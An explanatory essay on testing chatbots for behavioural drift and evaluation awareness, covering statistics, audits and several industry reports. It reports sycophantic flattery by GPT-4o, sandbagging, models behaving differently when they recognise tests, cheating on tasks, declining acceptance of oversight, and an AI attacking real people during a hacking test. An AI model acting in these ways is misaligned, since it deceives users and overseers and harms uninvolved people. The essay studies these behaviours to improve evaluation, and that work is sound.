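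The study became famous for its results on mathematics and code, which some people took as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, found serious problems with how the first version of the study had tested both. The study had asked GPT-4 whether 500 numbers were prime, and all 500 were. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 numbers that weren't prime and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" while the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". In their view, both versions were equally bad at the task, and only the default guess had changed. For code, the June version had started adding formatting marks around its programs, and the study had counted any program with extra text around it as a failure.

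In revising the study, Chen and colleagues removed the formatting marks from GPT-4's programs. The share that passed their tests then rose from 52% for the March version to 70% for the June version, so the apparent decline was an improvement. On an equal mix of prime and non-prime numbers, accuracy at identifying primes still fell from 84% to 51%, because the June version called nearly every number non-prime.

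The 84% is hard to reconcile with the claim that the March version was only guessing. The likely reason is that the two groups used non-primes of different difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about 95% of random non-primes in that range have a factor below 30. The March version may have recognised these easier numbers and guessed at the rest.

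A test in which the right answer is always "yes" can't distinguish skill from a habit of saying yes. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that updates change a model's behaviour much more than its capabilities. The June version had stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average response to the prime-number questions shrank from 638 characters to 4. A refusal test is meant to detect changes in behaviour, but they can make the results of a dangerous-capability test misleading, because a lower score after an update may only mean that the model has stopped following the test's instructions.

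### The update that OpenAI withdrew

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April 2025 update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for responses that got a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

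OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally had good results, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. The company's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

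Making the existing tests harder wouldn't have helped, because none of them covered the problem. The user trial was also poorly suited to finding it, since it measured how much people liked the responses, which was close to what the new reward signal had trained the model to maximise.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when the evidence was a tester's judgement rather than a number. The second change is probably more useful, because the next problem may again be one nobody has written a test for.

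### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

A paired comparison is the best way to find out whether an update has affected something the suite covers. Suppose a company runs the same 300 prompts on its chatbot before and after an update. The judge's verdict changes from safe to unsafe on 12 prompts, changes from unsafe to safe on 4, and stays the same on the other 284.

If the update made no difference, each of the 16 changes was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 4, in either direction, is

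*p* = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.08

The numbers in brackets count the ways in which 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of the 16 changes could have been improvements. This calculation is the exact McNemar test.

Pairing the two versions' results on each prompt makes a big difference. If the old version gave 30 unsafe responses and the new one 38, a test that treated these as results on unrelated prompts would give a *p*-value of about 0.30. It would count the variation between easy and hard prompts as noise, even though both versions were given the same prompts.

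A *p*-value of 0.08 is above the usual threshold of 0.05, but that doesn't show that the update is harmless. The team should read the 12 responses. If one of them gives real help with a poisoning, the company has something to fix regardless of the *p*-value. The team could also test more prompts. If another 300 gave the same results, the combined split would be 24 to 8 and the *p*-value about 0.007. Rewording the original 300 would add much less evidence, because a model tends to treat different wordings of one request alike.

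In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) writes six paraphrases of each question and treats the six as a single unit in the statistics. Kaplan also recommends a *null test*, which compares two samples of responses from the same model. The measured difference should be about zero, and its spread shows how much apparent drift noise alone can produce.

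Chen and colleagues ran a similar check in 2023. They gave each version of GPT-3.5 the opinion survey twice, and the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers changed. At a rate of 7%, 21 of 300 responses would change without any update. So the 16 changes aren't alarming in themselves, but it matters that most of them were for the worse.

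To see how much drift this kind of test can detect, Kaplan deliberately caused drift in two small open-weight models by training them on medical advice that was partly or wholly harmful. With a modest number of questions, the method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models rather than the judge, so asking more questions would improve precision more than finding a better judge.

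In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score didn't change, although the models had clearly become more self-interested and less willing to accept human oversight. A team that reports only a total score could miss this kind of drift. Similarly, on the medical exam in the 2023 study, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about 4 points, although 12.2% of its answers changed.

A judge that scores both versions of a model can still understate the difference between them. With error rates like FAR.AI's, it would shrink every difference by about a quarter, so a real increase of 4 points in unsafe responses would look like 3. The direction would still be right, but a small change would be easier to miss. Kaplan's argument that the judge's biases cancel out unless the change falls entirely within its blind spots is therefore a little optimistic.

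### Checking every week

A company that updates its chatbot often may want to repeat the comparison every week. If the comparisons are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Staff who investigate several false alarms a year will probably start to ignore real alarms.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the 52 weeks, which leaves about 0.1% for each. This keeps the yearly risk below 5%, but makes each check very insensitive. If 16 responses changed, at least 15 would have to change in the same direction to raise an alarm.

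Sequential methods do better because they carry evidence over from one week to the next. A basic version works like this:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Multiply the score by 1.5 for every response that has turned unsafe, and by 0.5 for every response that has turned safe.
3. Raise the alarm if the score reaches 20.

If changes are equally likely to go either way, the average multiplier is 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. A theorem in probability then guarantees that the chance of it *ever* reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team looks. (The multipliers come from a guess that after a bad update, three quarters of the changes will be for the worse. A poor guess makes the method slower but doesn't cause more false alarms.)

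A week with 12 changes for the worse and 4 for the better raises the score to 1.5¹² × 0.5⁴, or about 8.1, which is too low to trigger an alarm. A second week with the same counts raises it to about 66, which is high enough to trigger one.

The weakness of this version is that the score shrinks in quiet weeks. A single week with 8 changes in each direction cuts it to a tenth, so after a few quiet months a bad update would take a long time to show. A related method called CUSUM avoids this by never letting the score fall below 1. The team loses the guarantee on the chance of ever having a false alarm, but gets one on the average gap between false alarms. If the alarm goes off at 1,000, false alarms will be at least 1,000 changed responses apart on average, which is more than a year at 16 a week. A bad update that produced 12 changes for the worse and 4 for the better every week would set off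 the alarm in the fourth week.

These guarantees fail if the team compares every week's responses with one saved set from the old version. Suppose the old version usually fails a certain prompt but happened to pass it when the team saved the responses. That prompt will seem to have become unsafe nearly every week. The team should get new responses from both versions each time. If the old version won't stay available, the team can run every prompt on it many times before the update to learn how often it normally passes.

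### A fixed set and a renewed set

The weekly check needs a *regression set*, a fixed set of items that a team reruns after every update to detect behaviour that has got worse. The best candidates are items that earlier versions passed reliably, drawn from every kind of harm the suite covers, along with harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. If the judge and settings also stay the same, new failures point to a change in the system rather than in the test.

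The set can be easy, but it has to be large enough to reveal rare failures. If an update makes a chatbot fail 2% of a certain kind of request, 50 prompts of that kind will produce at least one failure 64% of the time, and 150 will do so 95% of the time.

A fixed test set can't reveal a problem that its writers didn't think of, as OpenAI discovered with sycophancy. It also becomes less informative if the developer fixes each failure by training on the prompts that exposed it. Anthropic's experiment with ethical dilemmas showed that this can raise the test score without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere. In another experiment, described by Kaplan, safety training on chat prompts made a misbehaving model look fine on chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

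So to find new kinds of failure, the team also needs a hard set that it renews regularly with new attacks, recent user complaints and anything that seemed slightly off to an expert tester. To compare two versions of the chatbot, the team has to run both on the same edition of this set.

When the company fixes a weakness, the team can move the prompts that revealed it into the regression set to detect whether a later update brings the weakness back. The team should keep a few similar prompts from the people who make the fix, then use those prompts to check whether the model has learned more than the particular examples.

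### Auditing a model from the outside

Outside evaluators can't inspect a commercial model's weights. In their study calibrating eight safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tried three tests that need only the model's responses. Each test requires more reference data than the one before.

| Test | What the evaluator needs | What it looks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person-fit | Calibrated items | An improbable pattern of passes and failures |
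| Ability shift | An earlier estimate of the model's ability as well | A general move up or down the scale |
| Response fingerprint | The model's earlier responses as well | Differences on individual items |

Exam boards look for cheating with person-fit statistics, which measure how surprising a student's pattern of right and wrong answers is for someone of their ability. Suppose a student has a 90% chance of passing each of five easy items and a 10% chance of passing each of five hard ones. The probability of passing all the easy items and failing all the hard ones is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The probability of the reverse is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion, although both patterns give a score of five out of ten.

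The researchers used it to look for *sandbagging*, meaning here the deliberate distortion of a test result. They used a system prompt to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models got this instruction for every item. Others got it only for the type of harm on which they were weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers flagged any run whose pattern was more improbable than those of 90% of ordinary models, so the test wrongly flags 10% of ordinary models by design.

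Person-fit caught 90% of the runs in which a model was extra cautious about its weakest area and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was extra cautious throughout, because such a model looks like one that really is strict. The ability-shift test, which re-estimates the model's ability from 40 items and compares the result with the earlier estimate, caught 84% of those runs. Together, the two tests caught 94–97% of the runs of each kind.

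Even with rates this good, most of the models an auditor flags could still be false alarms. If 5 models in 100 sandbag and the auditor catches nearly all of them, a 10% false-alarm rate means the auditor also flags 9 or 10 models that aren't sandbagging, about two thirds of all those flagged. A flag therefore justifies a closer look but doesn't establish that a model is sandbagging. The ability-shift test also can't distinguish a model that is pretending to be stricter from one that became stricter in an update, and it doesn't help if the model was already sandbagging when the auditor made the first estimate.

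Fingerprints can detect a swap between two models of similar ability. Of the 8,911 pairs of models in the study, 41 were too close for a 40-item ability test to separate on any benchmark, yet the models in those pairs typically disagreed on about a thousand individual items. The researchers also collected new responses from 16 services on 500 items each and matched them with older responses. They identified 13 of 14 distinct models, and the method correctly did not separate two listings that seemed to be the same model under different names.

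One model in the study had changed but kept the same name. Its responses disagreed with those from two months earlier on 33.6% of the TruthfulQA items, whereas repeated runs would normally disagree on about 2%. This normal level has to be measured on the same items with the same judge. With a judge that scores small differences in wording, the typical model's responses disagreed between runs on 25% of items, compared with 2.8% with a steadier judge on another benchmark.

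The models in the study sandbagged only because a prompt told them to. The researchers didn't test models trained to evade these audits, and they expect that a scheming model might be harder to catch because it could vary its responses more cleverly. A matching fingerprint shows that a service still behaves as it did, but the weights may have changed.

### Is the tested system the one people use?

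Researchers usually test models through the developer interface, or API, because it lets a program send thousands of prompts, but most people use the chatbot. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether results differ between the two. The researchers had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and ran 14 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both routes. For the chatbot, research assistants copied every message across by hand. For the API, the researchers used the model versions that OpenAI provides for evaluating the chatbot's behavior.

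GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the chatbot. It suggested outside help 40 times as often in the chatbot as through the API. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the chatbot, though the difference was smaller. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o in both settings, but a tester who used only the API would have overestimated the improvement in the chatbot. Because the differences go in opposite directions, no single correction can convert API results into chatbot results for both models.

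The API version of GPT-5 also seemed to change greatly between August and October 2025. In August it showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, and in October roughly the reverse. The August conversations came from an earlier benchmark with the same opening prompts, so differences in how the two research groups ran the conversations may have contributed. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations per condition and the human graders agreed only moderately. But the main results were the same whichever grader the researchers used.

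Kirgis and colleagues also note that OpenAI routes some sensitive conversations to models that reason at greater length, and that outsiders can't test this routing on a large scale. The amount of reasoning can matter a lot. One of the two models that Kaplan trained on harmful advice can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. This result comes from one small model, but operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so it would be sensible to test both settings.

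Safeguards can make an even larger difference. Before launching Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic tested whether its models could run a political influence campaign on their own. The latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards and safety training in place, but those two models completed more than half of the tasks without the safeguards. Both results are useful if readers know which one was measured with safeguards.

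Outside testers can't always find out which safeguards a deployed model has. Kapoor, the co-author of the 2023 critique, objected in June 2026 to undisclosed safeguards in Claude Fable 5. A researcher who doesn't know about a safeguard may attribute its effects to the model. Developers have a reason not to publish every detail of their filters, since attackers would read it too. But they could at least tell users when a safeguard has changed a response or passed the question to another model, so that testers could report those cases separately.

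A similar dispute arose before the American midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported on a study of seven AI services for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

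NPR reported in November 2026 that part of the test had used Claude's developer interface. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. That objection is reasonable in principle, and the experiment with GPT-4o shows that the interface can matter. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web interface, which largely answers the objection if it asked the same questions through both interfaces at about the same time. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections, so the October error rate may no longer describe Copilot.

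### What the EU's code requires after an update

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign its safety chapter commit to reassessing their most powerful models. Before releasing such a model, a company sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. Examples include new capabilities from further training or new tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident, and evidence that earlier tests were less valid than they seemed.

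If the company causes such a change deliberately, it has to finish a new full risk assessment before it releases the update. For its most capable models, it also has to send an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it sets in advance, such as dates or stages of development.

These rules cover changes to the deployed system as well as to the weights, but they depend heavily on what the company considers material. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, so a developer in its position might not have thought a full assessment was necessary. A company could limit this discretion by deciding before an update how large a change on its regression set would count as material.

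## What if models recognise the tests?

A suite can mislead a company even when it tests the exact system that users get, because the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*.

A model can recognise a test without saying so, and it can recognise one without acting any differently. Only a change in behaviour biases the score. The invented company's June model refused 39 of the 50 harmful prompts in the hard tier. Suppose it recognised 20 of the 50 as tests and refused 19 of those, but would have refused only 14 of them if it had taken them for real requests. The company would then see a refusal rate of 78%, when users would get 68%. In general,

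bias = *r* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

where *r* is the share of items that the model recognises, *p*₁ is its pass rate on those items, and *p*₀ is the pass rate it would have had on them if it hadn't recognised them. Here the bias is 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.70), or 10 percentage points. A model that recognised 96% of a suite but treated every request the same way would have no bias at all. Ivanov, who has built tests for covert misbehaviour, makes a related point. It would be acceptable for a model to suspect a test all the time, even with real users, because its test results would still be informative about its behaviour elsewhere.

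### Does recognition make models behave better?

In earlier research, models usually behaved better when they recognised a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. Tests of those models would have made them look safer than they were.

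Newer results are more mixed. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* quotes Google DeepMind researchers who found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial. It took more unethical actions when it interpreted the scenario as a puzzle or a hacking contest.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found something similar at OpenAI. They gave agents long tasks in which they had to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and compared the results with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

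An experiment supports that explanation. Telling the agent it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it the test's real objective shifted the rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a false objective shifted the rate substantially in the other. A suite can therefore also make a model look more reckless than it is. For example, an agent that finds a folder locked might decide the test is about resourcefulness and look for a way in, when with a real user it would have stopped and asked.

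It isn't always clear whether a model's belief that it is being tested caused its behaviour. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

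### Why the published percentages can't be compared

OpenAI says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which summarises a report by The Decoder. Other published results quantify this ability, but their methods differ.

The simplest method is to count how often a model mentions being tested. Fortune (2025) reported such a figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Forkast gives Apollo Research's figures for two OpenAI models. Anthropic also uses *white-box* methods, which look for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an early white-box result. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a stricter criterion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation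 awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes it from the system card. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects awareness to a concrete choice or action. The highest figure comes from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

| Model | Figure | What was counted | Source |
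| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 13% of transcripts | The model said it might be in a test | Fortune |
| GPT-5.5, a version from during development | 43% of samples | The model said it might be in an alignment test | Forkast |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% of samples | The same | Forkast |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 29% of transcripts | Internal signs that the model considered it might be in a test | *Evaluation Awareness* |
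| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% of transcripts | Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice | cheema |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | 96% of cases | The model considered that it might be in an alignment test | UK AISI |

The two 43% figures aren't comparable, because one counts what a GPT model said and the other counts what investigators inferred from a Claude model's internal activity. The 96% doesn't contradict the 43% for Mythos 5.2, since a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would have anyway.

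A drop in how often models say they are being tested is especially hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised fewer tests than GPT-5.5, or it may just have mentioned them less often. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5's awareness was significant and "not always verbalized". OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) describe the same difficulty with the company's o3 model in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They counted how often the model reasoned about grading or oversight that the scenario didn't mention. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, this reasoning fell from 54.9% of samples late in one stage of training to 2.7% in the released model, and bad actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to be honest or learned to leave that reasoning unstated.

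The measured rate of test recognition also depends on which items a suite contains. During the same stage of o3's training, the share of tests in which the model said it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% for alignment tests but stayed at zero for capability tests. A suite with a higher proportion of capability items would have produced a lower average rate for the same model.

Comparisons within one audit are much more reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 36%, Mythos 5.1 35% and Opus 5 32% by the same criterion that gave Mythos 5.2 its 43%. The audit of Mythos Preview used 2,300 sessions over about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, another set of notes on that system card. If the November audit was as large, and each scenario counts as only one observation, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 2 points. The 7-point rise from Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2 is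 then unlikely to be due to chance, though some of it could arise if the newer model's internal activity is easier to read.

### What Anthropic's figure leaves out

In a post on the forum LessWrong on 12 November, cheema credits Anthropic with measuring awareness and acknowledging that it lowers confidence in the company's safety results. But cheema argues that confusing wording and incomplete disclosure leave it unclear how common awareness was in the audit, and that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

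The second criticism matters more to anyone who has to use the scores. The 43% is roughly a value for *r* in the formula above, though it leaves out transcripts in which the model recognised the test but the investigators saw no effect on its choices. A reader can't correct the result without also knowing the difference between *p*₁ and *p*₀. If awareness had prevented bad behaviour in a tenth of those transcripts, the audit would have understated the rate of bad behaviour by 4.3 percentage points, which would be a lot for a model that rarely misbehaves. The bias would be close to zero if awareness had mostly affected how the model phrased its refusals.

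Anthropic has a method that might provide an estimate of how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Its April system card for Mythos Preview describes inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, which in principle lets researchers compare behaviour with and without them. The estimate would be imperfect, because suppressing part of a model's internal activity may also affect other behaviour, but a rough range would still be more useful than a prevalence figure alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

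### Are hard items easier to recognise?

Models may well recognise the tests in some suites, because designers trying to find a situation in which a safe model misbehaves often raise the stakes or add temptations until the scenario becomes implausible. Apollo Research (2025), for example, describes a test that includes documentation few real users would have. A model taking a ten-question exam reads there that its developers hope it does badly, because a high score will force them to make it unlearn things.

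Some direct evidence suggests that models are more likely to recognise a test when the scenario is strange. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested most often in strange scenarios, and Anthropic called this an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. Mythos Preview's clear mentions of being tested came mainly from the most extreme scenarios, such as one in which a misaligned AI has supposedly stolen the model, and from scenarios meant to indicate a test.

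The link between difficulty and recognition is still a conjecture, because these results sort scenarios by strangeness, not by how often models fail them. The link probably depends on what makes an item hard. The landlord's advert with an illegal condition is hard because it looks like an ordinary request, so a model has little reason to suspect a test. An item that is hard because it puts an agent under 12 levels of mounting pressure may be much easier to recognise as a test.

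If the conjecture is right, test recognition would distort calibration. Suppose each new generation of models recognises more of the hard tier's items as tests and behaves better when it does. The hard items would seem to get easier, and the team might conclude that the tier was saturated even though models would still fail the same requests from real users.

Familiarity could also make items recognisable, and there is evidence for this, though it comes from a capability test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a published test of finding information on the web, and then obtained the answers. Models can probably recognise published safety scenarios in the same way, and training on similar tests could add to the effect. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much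 about how we train*, suggests that developers remove descriptions of specific tests and oversight methods from training data, but says that the case for this rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument, and that experiments are still under way.

Keeping test items secret wouldn't be enough to prevent models from recognising tests. OpenAI did not train o3 on alignment tests during the stage of training when the model's stated awareness of them rose tenfold. A model can apparently learn to look for signs of a test in general, without having seen that particular test.

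### Measuring the change in behaviour

Deleting every transcript in which the model mentions a test and scoring the rest is easy but unreliable. The model may have recognised some of the remaining tests without saying so. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic says that selecting transcripts in which the model doesn't mention a test is far from enough to settle how it would behave outside the audit. The remaining items are also a biased sample, because the strangest ones are the most likely to be deleted. If the model behaved badly in a deleted transcript, the team also loses evidence that AISI's investigators say it should keep.

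A better method is to write two versions of each item, one realistic and one obviously artificial, with the same hazard and scoring rule. Suppose the invented company does this for the 50 harmful prompts in its hard tier. The model refuses 6 of them only in the artificial version and 1 only in the realistic version, so its refusal rate is 10 points higher when the test is obvious. A split at least as uneven as 6 to 1 would happen by chance about 12% of the time. With 100 pairs, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The company should also pair the harmless prompts, since a model that suspects a safety test may refuse more of those too.

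With this method, the realistic version is often longer and messier, which can make the hazard harder to spot. Changing a single sentence avoids that problem. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts an agent to cheat and added one line to say that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
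| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line hardly changed how often Fable 5.1 cheated, but Fable 5.2 cheated about a fifth as often with it as without it. Even the 34% may underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats when it suspects nothing, since it may sometimes recognise the task as a test without being told. For illustration, if it recognised the test in 40% of runs and cheated in 7% of those, it must have cheated in 52% of the rest to average 34%. Most of its apparent improvement over Fable 5.1 would then come from recognising the test.

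The experiment took a couple of days and covers one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Some other evidence supports the same reading. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average across peralice's benchmark, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, but it still cheated on an ordinary coding task whose scoring had exploitable flaws.

These results look inconsistent with those of Hsu and Arnesen, whose agents didn't react significantly to being told about an evaluation. Both the models and the wording differed. A line about measuring "agent behaviour" reveals part of the objective, and in OpenAI's experiment it was information about the objective that changed what agents did. A team that uses this method should therefore try several wordings and a neutral line of the same length.

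Estimates like these could help settle a disagreement that followed the July incident. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising the test.

The third option is to take items from real use, as OpenAI's deployment simulation does, so that everything leading up to the model's reply is genuine. Models sometimes reason about grading or oversight in real use, but this seems rare. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. Ivanov reports making tests for covert misbehaviour that were indistinguishable from production data, although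 a later model might detect differences that today's models miss.

Real conversations are a poor source of hard items because dangerous requests are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 belonged in the hard tier, the invented company would have to search 1.5 million to find 150. It could instead add the hazard to ordinary conversations, but the details would have to match the rest of the conversation. For example, a tool reply that contradicts an earlier file can reveal to the model that it is being tested.

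It would make sense to record how realistic each item in a graded suite is, separately from its difficulty. To measure this, the team could mix its items with real conversations and have several models estimate how likely each one is to be a test. If the hard tier were much more recognisable than the easy one, the team would know that the tiers differ in more than difficulty, and could write realistic replacements before the next calibration.
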